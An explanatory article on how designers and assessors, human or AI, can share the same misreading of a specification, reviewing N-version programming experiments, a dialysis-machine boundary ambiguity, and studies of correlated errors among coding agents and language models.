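# Shared misreading of a specification by AI designers and AI assessors

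## What a shared misreading is and how it escapes an assessor

A specification is a document that sets out what a system must do, and each statement in it is a requirement. Usually, a designer builds the system from the specification, and a separate assessor then judges whether the design meets the specification by reviewing the design, testing it or proving properties of it. Either may be a person, a team or an AI system, and a single project may use AI for both.

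The intended reading of a specification is what the people who want the system mean by each requirement. The designer and the assessor cannot look it up; they have only the text and their own knowledge to interpret it with. A shared misreading occurs when both depart from the intended reading in the same way. The design will then match what the assessor expects, and the assessor will approve a system that does the wrong thing.

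A system can therefore be wrong without anybody noticing. *A Survey of Software Fault Tolerance Techniques* (Smith, 1988) discusses a proposal to define failure as disagreement with an "Authoritative System Reference", in essence an ideal specification. Under this definition, a failure counts even if nobody observes it, as long as someone who applied the reference strictly could have. The intended reading serves as the same kind of reference for a single requirement.

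### N-version programming

Much of the evidence on shared misreadings comes from attempts to keep software working despite its own faults. Hardware engineers run several copies of a component so that working copies can outvote a broken one. Copies of a program all contain the same bugs, so this only works for software if separate people write the programs. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a method called N-version programming, in which two or more teams that do not talk to one another each write a program, called a version, from the same specification. All the versions run on the same input, and a voter takes the majority's output as correct. The idea is older than electronics. Avizienis quotes Dionysius Lardner, who recommended in 1834 that "separate and independent computers" repeat each calculation, preferably by different methods.

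The benefit depends on the versions failing on different inputs. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives the arithmetic for the ideal case: if failures are independent, the chance that two programs fail together is the product of their separate chances. Two versions that each fail on one input in a thousand would then fail together on one in a million, and a majority of three would be wrong on about three in a million. If instead a single fault, present in all three versions, causes every failure, the versions fail on the same inputs, the vote is wrong on one input in a thousand, and the extra versions give no benefit. Even two faulty versions can make the vote wrong, since together they outvote a correct one.

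A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions of a program give wrong output on the same input. A common-mode fault is a fault with one cause that appears in several versions, or in both a design and its assessment. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson) found many more coincident failures among 27 programs than would be expected if the programs failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) found the same among programs written by AI.

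A designer and an assessor are the smallest case, N = 2. Avizienis treats this case separately because two versions, or one program and one acceptance test, can reveal a disagreement but cannot form a majority to settle it. The usual response to a disagreement is to go to a safe state. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that switches its signals to red when its two programs differ. Bishop points out that such a pair is unsafe only if both halves are faulty. That is a strong reason to use a pair, but a shared misreading makes both halves faulty.

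Some engineers went further and used agreement between versions as an oracle, the means of deciding whether a test output is correct, because working out correct outputs by hand takes a lot of work. They proposed running two versions on a great many inputs and accepting every output on which the two agreed. Knight and Leveson object that two earlier experiments did this with no independent check, and so could have missed any error common to both versions. The same objection applies to an assessor who passes a design because it behaves as the assessor expected.

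### Three causes of common faults

Avizienis calls the specification the "hard core" of the method. Every team starts from it, so its defects push otherwise independent teams towards related faults. But in one NASA experiment that Bishop reviews, near-identical faults came largely from misunderstanding the specification or from not understanding the problem. It helps to separate these three causes (a defective specification, a misunderstood specification and a misunderstood problem) because they call for different remedies.

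Some requirements are ambiguous, meaning that their wording allows more than one reasonable reading. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) gives the example of an air-traffic display that must use a small format "for up to 12 aircraft". With exactly 12 aircraft, either format is defensible. Ron and colleagues found a subtler case in the specification they gave to coding agents, which describes a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Two of its conditions compare an angle between radar points with a threshold. A programmer can measure the interior angle or the complementary one, and in exact arithmetic the choice makes no difference. But the specification requires programs to compare numbers with limited precision, so the two methods give different answers very close to the threshold. Some versions were marked wrong there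 only because the researchers' reference program measured the other angle.

Another cause is an omission or an error in the text. When a specification omits a case, each reader must fill it in. Mashkoor's *The Hemodialysis Machine Case Study* gives requirements for a dialysis machine, which pumps a patient's blood through a filter and back into the body. The software must stop the blood flow if a sensor detects too much air in the returning blood. None of the air-detection requirements gives a period over which the software should add small bubbles together, so a designer has to choose one. The same group of requirements also contains an error. The software must update the air volume every "1 mS", but mS is the symbol for a unit of electrical conductance. Everyone will take it to mean a millisecond, so this error does no harm. A wrong but believable number could cause harm, because designer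 and assessor would both follow it.

The remaining cause is the difficult requirement, which is unambiguous but which readers still often get wrong. Two further conditions in the interceptor specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the agents' programs computed the circle through the three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the smallest circle is centred on (2, 0) and has a radius of 2, while the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. If the permitted radius were 3, these programs would wrongly find that the points do not fit. An assessor who makes the same geometric mistake will approve the program.

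Clarification means that someone with authority over the requirements says which reading is intended. It can remove ambiguities, omissions and errors in the text, provided somebody asks and the answer reaches both designer and assessor. It cannot remove difficulty. For example, a customer asked whether the three points should fit inside the circle would only confirm what is written. A hint about geometry might well help, but that would be teaching the reader how to solve the problem rather than clarifying the requirement. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors in their experiment to weaknesses in the specification, which seems fair for the angles but not for the circles.

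Ambiguity and omission are harder to separate. Berry and colleagues cite an account in which missing information, like poor wording, is a source of ambiguity. The distinction matters little in practice, because asking the same person the same question resolves either one.

### The dialysis machine at 200 mL/min

The limit on air in Mashkoor's machine depends on how fast blood flows past the sensor. The limit is 0.2 mL for a flow "in the range of 0 to 200 mL/min", 0.3 mL for a flow "in the range of 200 to 400 mL/min", and 0.5 mL for a flow "greater than 400 mL/min". The words "greater than" put a flow of exactly 400 mL/min in the middle band, but a flow of exactly 200 mL/min falls in both the first and second bands, which have different limits. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) found this conflict by comparing repeated translations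 of the text into logic.

The machine can apply only one limit at a time, so anyone who builds it must assign 200 mL/min to a band, knowingly or not. The choice matters only when the flow is exactly 200 mL/min and there is more than 0.2 mL of air but no more than 0.3 mL. With 0.25 mL of air, for example, the machine keeps pumping under the 0.3 mL limit but stops the blood flow and sounds an alarm under the 0.2 mL limit.

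Suppose that the people who wanted the machine meant the upper threshold, 0.3 mL, to apply at 200 mL/min. (Mashkoor's document does not establish this, and Hall and Eiers's reworded requirements put 200 in the lower band.) The assessor tests the design at 200 mL/min with 0.25 mL of air.

| | Assessor right: expects the machine to keep pumping | Assessor wrong: expects the machine to stop |
|---|---|---|
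| **Designer right:** the machine keeps pumping | Reports a pass (correct pass) | Reports a fault (false alarm) |
| **Designer wrong:** the machine stops | Reports a fault (caught fault) | Reports a pass (silent failure) |

The four situations produce only two kinds of report, so someone who receives a pass cannot tell whether it is a correct pass or a silent failure. A reported fault may also be wrong, but it draws attention to the flow of 200 mL/min, and asking the customer will then show who was right. If nobody asks, a designer who accepts a false alarm will change a correct design into an incorrect one. The next assessment will pass, and the project will have moved from the top right of the table to the bottom right.

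Both parties might have good reasons to choose 0.2 mL. The value 400 belongs to the lower of its two neighbouring bands, so by analogy 200 should too. The smaller limit also looks like the cautious choice for a medical device. Any careful reader of the document could find these reasons, so both parties may settle on the same limit and, under this supposition, both be wrong.

More careful testing or proof does not expose a shared misreading. The assessor in the example tested the boundary, as testers are taught to do, but took the expected result from their own reading of the requirement. A proof has the same weakness, because the assessor must first translate the requirement into logic (a formalization), and the translation will repeat the misreading of 0.2 mL at 200. Smith gives the example of a sorting program. One can prove that its output is in alphabetical order without proving that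 the output contains the same items as the input, and such a proof is valid but does not address the problem. Hall and Eiers warn that an AI model that translates requirements may silently pick one reading, and verification can then succeed on the wrong specification.

The error in this example is fairly mild, since it interrupts treatment needlessly. If the customer had meant 0.2 mL and both readers had chosen 0.3 mL, the machine would have let up to 0.1 mL more air past the sensor before reacting, and the assessor would still have passed it.

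The table also assumes that a requirement has only two possible readings. If it has three or more, the designer and assessor can both misread it in different ways, and their disagreement may still expose the problem. The error escapes the assessor when both misread the requirement in the same way.

### Ambiguities that split readers and ambiguities that stay silent

Readers interpret some ambiguous requirements differently. For example, one party may assign a value of 200 to the lower band and another to the upper, and a test at 200 will show the difference. Other ambiguous requirements lead every reader to the same wrong interpretation, so comparing their interpretations reveals no disagreement.

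Research on ambiguity has often concentrated on ambiguities that divide readers. In *A Methodology for Automatic Identification of Nocuous Ambiguity*, Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2010) call an ambiguity "nocuous" if different people read it differently and "innocuous" if they read it alike. For instance, they asked 13 computing professionals what "they" refers to in a rule about which tasks "they supervise". Twelve chose the supervisors and one chose the tasks, which makes the ambiguity innocuous at an 80% agreement threshold. This is a sensible way to predict disagreement among readers, but it would be a bad guide to what a designer and an assessor can get wrong together, because an ambiguity counts as innocuous even if the reading everyone shares is not the intended one.

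Berry and colleagues discuss a real example. One requirement for a water tank was to stop the pumps whenever the level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The software engineers took this to mean that the level must not dip below 100 metres at any moment during the four seconds. But the tank had large, rapid waves. If the average level is 101 metres and the waves rise and fall by two metres, each trough reaches 99 metres. As long as a trough passes every few seconds, the pumps never shut off, even though the water can be dangerously high the whole time. The rule could also have referred to the mean level over four seconds, the median, or the root mean square (a kind of average that gives extra weight to high values). The engineers did not notice that there was a choice. Berry and colleagues, who were writing a handbook on ambiguity, admit that they also missed it when they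 first read the example.

Unconscious disambiguation is when a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind for the only one. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, by Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, offers an explanation of why it goes undetected. They held 34 simulated interviews between customers and an analyst, and they define ambiguity as any difference between what the customer meant and what the analyst understood. In their model, the analyst first interprets a statement and then checks whether the interpretation fits everything else the analyst believes about the project. The analyst asks a question if a wrong interpretation clashes with those beliefs, but accepts it if it fits. This explanation is plausible, but the interviews can only illustrate it, because they collected the statements that the analyst perceived as ambiguous and so could not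 include a misreading that nobody noticed.

Adding readers gives only limited protection against a shared misreading. Berry and colleagues describe a test proposed by Davis, in which ten people interpret a sentence and it is considered probably ambiguous if their interpretations differ. They object that an eleventh person might still find a new reading. The test can also miss silent ambiguities, because ten software engineers could have agreed about the water tank and all been wrong.

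Who the readers are matters more, because an ambiguity goes unnoticed only among readers who interpret it the same way. Berry and colleagues note that in many other branches of engineering the standard interpretation of the pump rule would be the root mean square. Had an engineer from one of those branches assessed the pump software, the two readings would have given different results in the first test with waves, and somebody would have had to ask what the rule meant.

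## Judging the risk from experiments with human programming teams

In experiments mostly from the 1980s, researchers had several teams write the same program from one specification, then compared the results to measure how often separate readers make the same mistake. The teams were all designers, but any two can represent a designer and an assessor who works out the right answers from the specification. If two versions contain the same misreading, either team would have approved the other's program on that point.

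The experiments all found that shared faults are common enough to matter. The number of these faults that came from the specification varied between experiments, partly because the programs had been tested to different degrees before the faults were counted.

### Two reactor-protection studies

Researchers at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in Germany (KFK) obtained three versions of a reactor-trip program, written from one specification in three programming languages. A reactor-trip program shuts a reactor down when something goes wrong. According to Bishop, the researchers found 104 faults, of which 12 came from the specification. After acceptance testing 18 faults were left, 10 of them from the specification, so the specification's share rose from 12% to 56%. If the 18 are among the 104, as Bishop's wording suggests, testing removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only 2 of the 12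 specification faults.

Testing removes many slips but few misreadings, because testers usually work out the expected outputs from the same specification that the programmers used. If a programmer types the wrong variable name, the output differs from what the tester expects, so the test fails and the programmer corrects the slip. But when a programmer fills a gap in the specification in a plausible way, the tester may expect the same output, or may never have thought of the missing case and so have no test for it. Misreadings therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors with each round of testing.

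Bishop names incompleteness and ambiguity as the specifications' main deficiencies, and reports that in ten cases at KFK two of the three versions shared a fault. Bishop does not say that these ten cases are the same as the ten specification faults that survived.

The Project on Diverse Software (PODS), which tried to imitate normal industrial development, gave a more extreme result (Bishop, Esp and colleagues, *PODS*, 1986). Teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote and tested a program to shut down a reactor that produces too much power. The researchers then ran the three programs on the same inputs and examined every difference in output, a method called back-to-back testing. The programmers were experienced and the quality control was good, and Bishop reports that no design-related faults turned up at this stage. Every fault came from an omission or an ambiguity in the requirements.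 Five faults were in only one version, and two were in two versions.

These seven faults amount to nine misreadings if each team's are counted separately. If one team is the designer and one of the other two is picked at random as the assessor, either possible assessor would have noticed the five misreadings that only one team made. For each of the four that two teams made, one of the two possible assessors would have made the same mistake. On average, the assessor would have missed two of the nine, or 22%.

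That figure is rough because it is based on very few faults, and it is probably too low. Back-to-back testing cannot reveal a misreading that all three teams made, so nobody knows whether PODS had any such misreadings.

### Twenty inertial navigation programs

NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored a much larger experiment in 1985, in which twenty two-person teams of graduate students at four universities worked from one specification. Their programs had to estimate an aircraft's acceleration from eight accelerometers mounted on four triangular faces. Each program also had to exclude failed accelerometers, which it identified partly by comparing measurements from different faces, in checks known as edge relations.

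The programs first had to pass 75 acceptance tests. Meanwhile, the teams' questions had exposed a number of problems in the specification, and the experimenters added clarifications and amendments to it. Twenty new programmers then took over the programs and corrected any failures in about 1,200 certification tests. The experimenters judged outputs against a "golden" program that they had tested and inspected very thoroughly, although it turned out to contain a fault too. Finally, they ran the programs on more than 900,000 inputs from simulated flights.

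The table lists each fault that remained in more than one program after the acceptance tests, and the main cause the experimenters gave for it.

| Fault | Programs (of 20) | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Left out certain calculations for a sensor that had already failed | 15 | Unclear specification |
| Did not cut sensor readings down to 12 bits as instructed | 11 | Incomplete analysis |
| Rounded the displayed acceleration wrongly | 10 | Incomplete analysis |
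| Put a newly required voting routine in the wrong place or misused its results | 9 | Poor communication of a change |
| Began isolating a faulty sensor when two or three edge relations failed | 7 | Ambiguous specification |
| Crashed when every sensor had failed, usually by dividing by zero | 7 | Incomplete analysis |
| Combined values from two frames of reference | 5 | Incomplete analysis |
| Declared the whole system failed when one edge relation failed | 5 | Incomplete analysis |
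| Did not process four failed edge relations | 5 | Lack of knowledge |
| Looked for faulty sensors in the wrong frame of reference | 3 | Lack of knowledge |
| Assumed that three failed edge relations had a face in common | 3 | Lack of knowledge |
| Crashed in the display routine | 3 | Incomplete analysis |
| Converted feet to metres with a slightly wrong factor | 3 | Incomplete analysis |
| Began isolating a faulty sensor when one, two or three edge relations failed | 2 | Ambiguous specification |

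Fewer than 20% of the roughly 80 distinct faults in the experiment occurred in more than one program. This percentage understates how often teams shared faults, because a fault in 15 programs counts only once. The shared faults in the table appeared 88 times in total, or more than four times per program, while the remaining faults averaged about three per program, so the average team had more shared faults than unique ones.

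The experimenters analysed 26 faults in the areas where programs tended to fail together, though some of these faults affected only one program. They judged that 5 were due mainly to poor communication of the requirements, 11 to incomplete analysis and 10 to lack of knowledge, and for many faults they also gave a second cause. So problems with the specification caused relatively few faults, but those 5 affected nearly seven programs each on average, compared with a little over three for the other 21.

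Eleven teams got the instruction to use only 12 bits of each reading wrong, even though it was explicit. The experimenters' category of "incomplete analysis" includes misunderstanding a correct specification, so some of its 11 faults are shared misreadings too. Counting only the faults that come from a defective specification therefore underestimates how often a designer and an assessor misread a specification in the same way.

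An assessor would have given less protection against faults that more teams shared. If a designer with the fault found in 15 programs had been paired at random with one of the other 19 teams, the chance that the assessor had the same fault was 14 in 19, or 74%. For the ambiguity that led seven teams to the same reading, the chance was 6 in 19, or 32%. Two other teams misread the same rule about edge relations in a different way, and either could have exposed the problem. For a fault in only two programs, the chance was 5%.

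Bishop gives a much smaller maximum for this experiment, with no fault in more than five versions. The experimenters report in their summary that some faults occurred in half of the versions, although their table shows one fault in 15 versions. The test phase explains most of the difference between Bishop's figure and theirs. After the certification tests, the most widespread remaining fault, a failure to process four failed edge relations, was in exactly five programs. Bishop's figure is right for programs that have been through certification, but 15 is closer to what an assessor faces when starting with the original text and a fresh design.

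Certification also removed every specification fault, which looks like the opposite of what happened at KFK. But the certification testers had more than the original text to work from, because the experimenters had already settled the disputed requirements and the golden program supplied the expected answers. This fits the explanation that testers miss misreadings because they share them, and that a tester with better information can find them. The number and design of the tests may also explain the result, since certification used about sixteen times as many tests as acceptance, and the experimenters had designed most of them to cover unusual cases.

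*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, an earlier analysis of the same programs, shows that a second version helps little with the hardest shared faults. It covers 61 faults, seven of them common to several programs. Back-to-back testing of pairs could have eliminated about 90% of all the faults, but even testing five programs together could have detected only four of the seven common ones. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would easily have found them. Only two were difficult to find, and ambiguities in the specification caused both.

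Programs can also agree on a wrong answer for different reasons. All eight programs in one NASA group reported the same wrong system status on the same input, and the experimenters could not trace this to any single fault. The status has only two possible values, so any two programs that get it wrong must agree. An assessor who compares only a yes-or-no result with the design's can therefore miss a fault even without sharing a misreading with the designer.

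### The same problem with a corrected specification

Seventeen years later, an experiment with the same navigation problem came close to testing the effect of a better specification. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk report on 34 teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong who wrote the program in 2002 from the mature version of the specification. They attribute all the shared faults found during development to design and implementation, and none to the specification.

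Several old mistakes still recurred. Four teams failed to reduce the readings to 12 bits, one used the wrong frame of reference, and others miscalculated the threshold for an edge check. Mistakes in the display routine were the most widespread, and one of them appeared in 13 programs, although the specification described the routine clearly. Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers neglected it because it was simple and not critical. Division by zero disappeared, perhaps because programming courses had begun to teach students to avoid it. The trouble with the voting routine, which had followed a change to the original specification, also disappeared.

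This is what we would expect if clarification removes ambiguities but leaves difficult or easily overlooked requirements unchanged. In the final trial, two programs failed together on only 57 of 100,000 inputs, and the same badly written program was involved every time. In the NASA trial, programs failed together on more than 21,000 of about 920,000 inputs. But the Hong Kong programs had already passed about 1,200 tests, and the students had different training and used a different language, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to the corrected specification.

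### Failing together without a faulty specification

Knight and Leveson provide the strongest evidence that programs can fail together because of programmers' errors rather than flaws in the specification. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of the launch interceptor program. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove ambiguities found in an earlier experiment with the same problem. They answered questions by email and sent the answer to everyone if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

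The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but this happened 1,255 times. Knight and Leveson calculated that the excess was about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

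The risk of shared failure varied widely from pair to pair. One Irvine program failed on 936 inputs, including all 323 on which one Virginia program failed. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input. But of the 90 possible pairings of a Virginia program with an Irvine program in which each failed at least once, 54 had no failures in common. An average over all pairs would therefore be a poor guide to the risk for any particular designer and assessor.

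Knight and Leveson found 45 faults and estimated that about half involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which at limited precision can give a different answer near the threshold. The programs also had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson blame a poor grasp of numerical analysis and geometry. In their opinion, none of the common faults involved an ambiguity, inconsistency or deficiency in the specification.

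The same faults also show that a shared mistake need not produce shared failures. Each of the four programs that compared cosines failed between 71 and 206 times because of that mistake, but two or more of them failed on the same input only eight times. Different mistakes can also make programs fail together. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures to errors in the code. Some programs contained equivalent logical errors, which they took to mean that parts of the problem were harder than others. They also found apparently different errors that made programs fail together, because certain special cases caused difficulty in several parts of the solution.

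Bishop offers another explanation for the excess of coincident failures, one that requires no shared mistake. Any one of many groups of radar points can satisfy a launch condition. If a program misjudges one group, the error stays hidden whenever another group satisfies the condition. Unrelated errors in two programs will therefore show up on the same inputs, those where no other group satisfies the condition, and the programs will fail together more often than they would by chance. Bishop estimates that this effect could multiply coincident failures by ten or even a hundred in this program, and the observed excess was about tenfold. The effect cannot account for the equivalent mistakes that Brilliant and colleagues found in the code, but it makes the count of 1,255 coincident failures a poor measure of how often the programmers misunderstood the same thing.

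### Was the specification really innocent?

Knight and Leveson had good reasons for concluding that the specification was not to blame, since they relied on a careful independent review and experience from the earlier experiment. Bishop still calls their conclusion a claim, and later evidence weakens it. The cosine fault closely resembles the ambiguity about angles that Ron and colleagues found in the same specification. In both cases a programmer chose between two calculations that give different answers only because of limited precision. Knight and Leveson called their case a programmer's mistake, while Ron and colleagues called theirs a weakness of the specification. Both descriptions are defensible, which suggests that the number of faults attributed to each cause in all these experiments depends partly on who classified them.

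A long public dispute about the experiment did not settle this point. Avizienis and three former students argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that nobody had data to support this, and that the NASA programs had also failed the test of independence even though their developers used a method close to the critics' own. The only specific complaint Knight and Leveson could find about the specification was that it was short, at 6 pages against 64 in the critics' own project. The critics did not point to an ambiguous requirement. Knight and Leveson had kept the specification short on purpose by leaving out algorithms.

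The argument about testing matters more to an assessor. Knight and Leveson reason that if programmers are likely to make certain mistakes, the people who construct the test data are likely to make them too. They cite Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They also say that no data show that any kind of testing affects related faults. That last claim is too strong, because certification in the NASA experiment reduced the most widespread fault from 15 programs to 5. Their reasoning does hold for testers who have only the original text to work from.

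The common faults in Knight and Leveson's student programs survived acceptance because they rarely caused a failure. A misreading shared by programmers and testers does not explain their survival, since Knight and Leveson, not the students, supplied the tests. One of the straight-line faults caused 231 failures in a million inputs, so 200 random tests had less than a 5% chance of catching it. Ten thousand tests would have had about a 90% chance. More tests help with a rare fault as long as the expected answers are right.

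### What an assessor may infer

The first thing to find out about a check is where its expected results came from. If the assessor worked them out from the same text the designer used, a pass is good evidence that the designer made few slips but weak evidence that the designer understood the requirements. At KFK, testing removed more than four-fifths of all the faults but hardly any of those from the specification, so a long list of corrected faults would not have justified confidence about the rest. Using several methods does not help with a misreading they all rely on, but it helps with ordinary faults. *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, from the University of California, Irvine, reports that most faults were found by only one of the techniques it compared.

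These experiments don't establish a general rate of shared misreading. The rough figures above range from 5% to 74%, depending mostly on the requirement. Shape of Code remarks that people often suspect the common specification of causing common mistakes, but the blogger knows of no published study of the question. KFK, PODS and the NASA experiment do bear on it, but none of them varied only the quality of the specification. The Hong Kong project comes closest, but too much else had changed by then.

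The rates are also likely to be underestimates, because the researchers had to decide what counted as correct. Knight and Leveson admit that all 27 programs and the reference program might share a fault, and they rightly say that this would only strengthen their case against independence. But it would also make the causes of shared faults harder to judge. A misreading that everyone made, including whoever wrote the reference program, is the kind most likely to come from the specification, and nobody would have counted it.

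Most of the programmers were students. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 21 of the 27 had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Professionals made fewer programming errors in PODS, but all the faults that remained came from the specification. Knight and Leveson note that the program by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. Programming experience does not tell a reader what the customer meant, though experience in the application might. The experiments provide little evidence about the effect of application experience.

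The programs were also small, with at most about 1,000 lines in the launch interceptor experiment and about 4,500 in the Hong Kong one, while real control systems can have millions. Knight and Leveson point out that many faults in large systems arise in the connections between components, and a small program has few of these. They defend using small programs by arguing that a project would probably duplicate only its most critical functions, which may well be small. That is fair for N-version programming, but an assessor usually has to judge the whole system.

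Evidence from real systems is mixed. Knight and Leveson cite Taylor's report of common faults in about half of the redundant software systems then in practical use in Europe. An overview from City St George's, University of London, says that such systems had no reported safety-relevant failures due to software design faults after many years of service. Both can be true, because a common fault does no harm until an input triggers it, and even then the resulting failure may not be dangerous. A good service record offers some reassurance about the system that has it, but little about a new design that an assessor has just approved.

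Finally, the teams in these experiments worked without seeing one another's programs. Many assessors read the design before forming their own view of the requirements, and may conclude from a plausible design that the designer's reading is the only possible one. If so, they would share more of the designer's misreadings than a separate team would, and the figures from these experiments would understate the risk.

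## Whether AI models from different makers misread the same requirements

Someone commissioning an AI check of an AI design can pick an assessor from a different company than the model that produced the design, in the hope that it will read the requirements differently. The evidence suggests that this helps a little, and that the assessor's accuracy matters more than who made it.

### The launch interceptor experiment with coding agents

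Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, language models equipped with software to write files and run programs. They used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each model attempted the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Every agent received the original specification word for word, 15 worked examples and the routine for comparing numbers with limited precision.

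Forty-eight programs passed all 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 produced no program, five crashed and only four gave a wrong answer, so the tests removed very few misreadings. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 output bits differed from the reference program's. Twenty-seven programs never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. On 429 inputs, two or more programs failed.

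They used Knight and Leveson's test to check whether 429 coincident failures are more than chance would produce. Each program's own failure rate gives the chance that it fails on a given input. If failures are independent, these rates also give the chance that no program fails and the chance that exactly one does. Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance that two or more fail, which comes to 115.36 expected coincident failures over a million inputs. The z-statistic is the gap between the observed and expected counts divided by the standard deviation, which is about 10.7. It is 29.2, far above the threshold for rejecting independence.

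A large z shows that failures are not independent, but it is a poor measure of how much two programs have in common. The Rust programs alone had a z of 187 because they had 419 coincident failures, when only about five would be expected by chance. The z for all 48 programs is lower, partly because the worst program failed so often that many coincidences would be expected by chance.

Ron and colleagues calculated a correlation called φ (phi) for individual pairs of programs. φ equals 1 if the two programs fail on exactly the same inputs and is close to 0 if their failures overlap no more than chance predicts. It is undefined if either program never fails, so they could calculate it only for pairs among the 21 programs that failed at least once.

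| | Same agent system | Different agent systems |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of admitted programs | 221 | 907 |
| Pairs in which both programs failed at least once | 52 | 158 |
| Pairs that failed on exactly the same inputs (φ = 1) | 34 | 87 |

When both programs had faults, they failed identically in 65% of the pairs from the same agent system and 55% of the pairs from different ones. As a share of all pairs, the figures are 15% and 10%. Using a different agent system therefore made identical failures less likely, but not by much. The comparison is slightly biased against switching companies, because OpenCode ran some of Google's Gemma models, so a few of the pairs from different systems share a maker. Changing the programming language did not help much either, since 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs with a defined φ failed identically.

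All but one of the 121 identical pairs came from a single group of 16 programs. If program A fails on the same inputs as B, and B on the same inputs as C, then all three match, so identical programs form groups. With 21 failing programs, 121 identical pairs are possible only if one group has 16 programs and another has two. Suppose one of the 16 is the design, and the assessor takes the expected results from one of the other 47 programs, picked at random. The chance that the assessor's program has exactly the same failures is 15 in 47, or 32%.

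Choosing Codex as the assessor would have avoided this risk. None of the 11 admitted Codex programs failed on any input, so any of them would have exposed every failure in the other programs. But a client would have had to know in advance to choose Codex.

### Was the specification to blame?

Ron and colleagues' analysis of the faults does not support their view that the specification was the main cause, at least for the failures that programs shared.

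Most failures involved conditions 9 and 14, the difficult requirements about fitting three points inside a circle. Many programs computed the wrong circle. One faulty program, written in Pascal by Claude Sonnet 4.5, first checks that no two points are further apart than the circle's diameter. That check makes sense only as part of testing whether the points fit inside the circle, which suggests that the model understood the requirement but got the geometry wrong.

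The ambiguity about angles is in conditions 3 and 10. The programs that Ron and colleagues describe as failing on those conditions all came from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. So the experiment does not show that this ambiguity misled models from different makers in the same way.

The Rust programs' failures can be used to estimate how much each cause contributed. These programs failed only on the two circle conditions, and at least two of them failed together on 419 inputs. The circle error was therefore involved in at least 419 of the 429 coincident failures, or 98%. The angles or any other cause could be wholly responsible for at most ten. Shape of Code recounted the data and found 424 coincident failures among the Rust programs, which slightly strengthens this conclusion.

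The other faults were mostly plain mistakes too. Some programs used a wrong formula for a circle's radius, measured the distance to a line segment instead of to an infinite line, or did not check whether a condition applied. Ron and colleagues call these implementation errors. Their abstract more accurately says that many shared failures occur where the specification is "particularly hard or ambiguous", but in this experiment nearly all of them occurred where it was hard rather than ambiguous.

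A client who clarified the text would have prevented very few of the shared failures. Changing the model would have prevented them only if the new model happened to get the geometry right.

Ron and colleagues also tested majority voting within all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs, and the worst case fell from 10,469 failures to 419.

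Those averages somewhat overstate the benefit of voting. The worst program produced more than half of all the failures, and without it the average single program would have failed about 173 times. Two sound programs can outvote one very bad one, but any group with two of the 16 identical programs still fails on all the inputs where those programs fail. Voting therefore helped most with faults that an ordinary second opinion would also have exposed.

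### How often two wrong models give the same wrong answer

The interceptor experiment used a single specification. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors far more broadly, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

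When two of the 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but once Kim and colleagues had allowed for accuracy and other characteristics, the difference was only about two percentage points on HELM and seven on Hugging Face. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

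Later studies also found that models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, yet a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Surprising events will push any forecasters' errors in the same direction, but the typical correlation between human forecasters is only 0.1 to 0.3.

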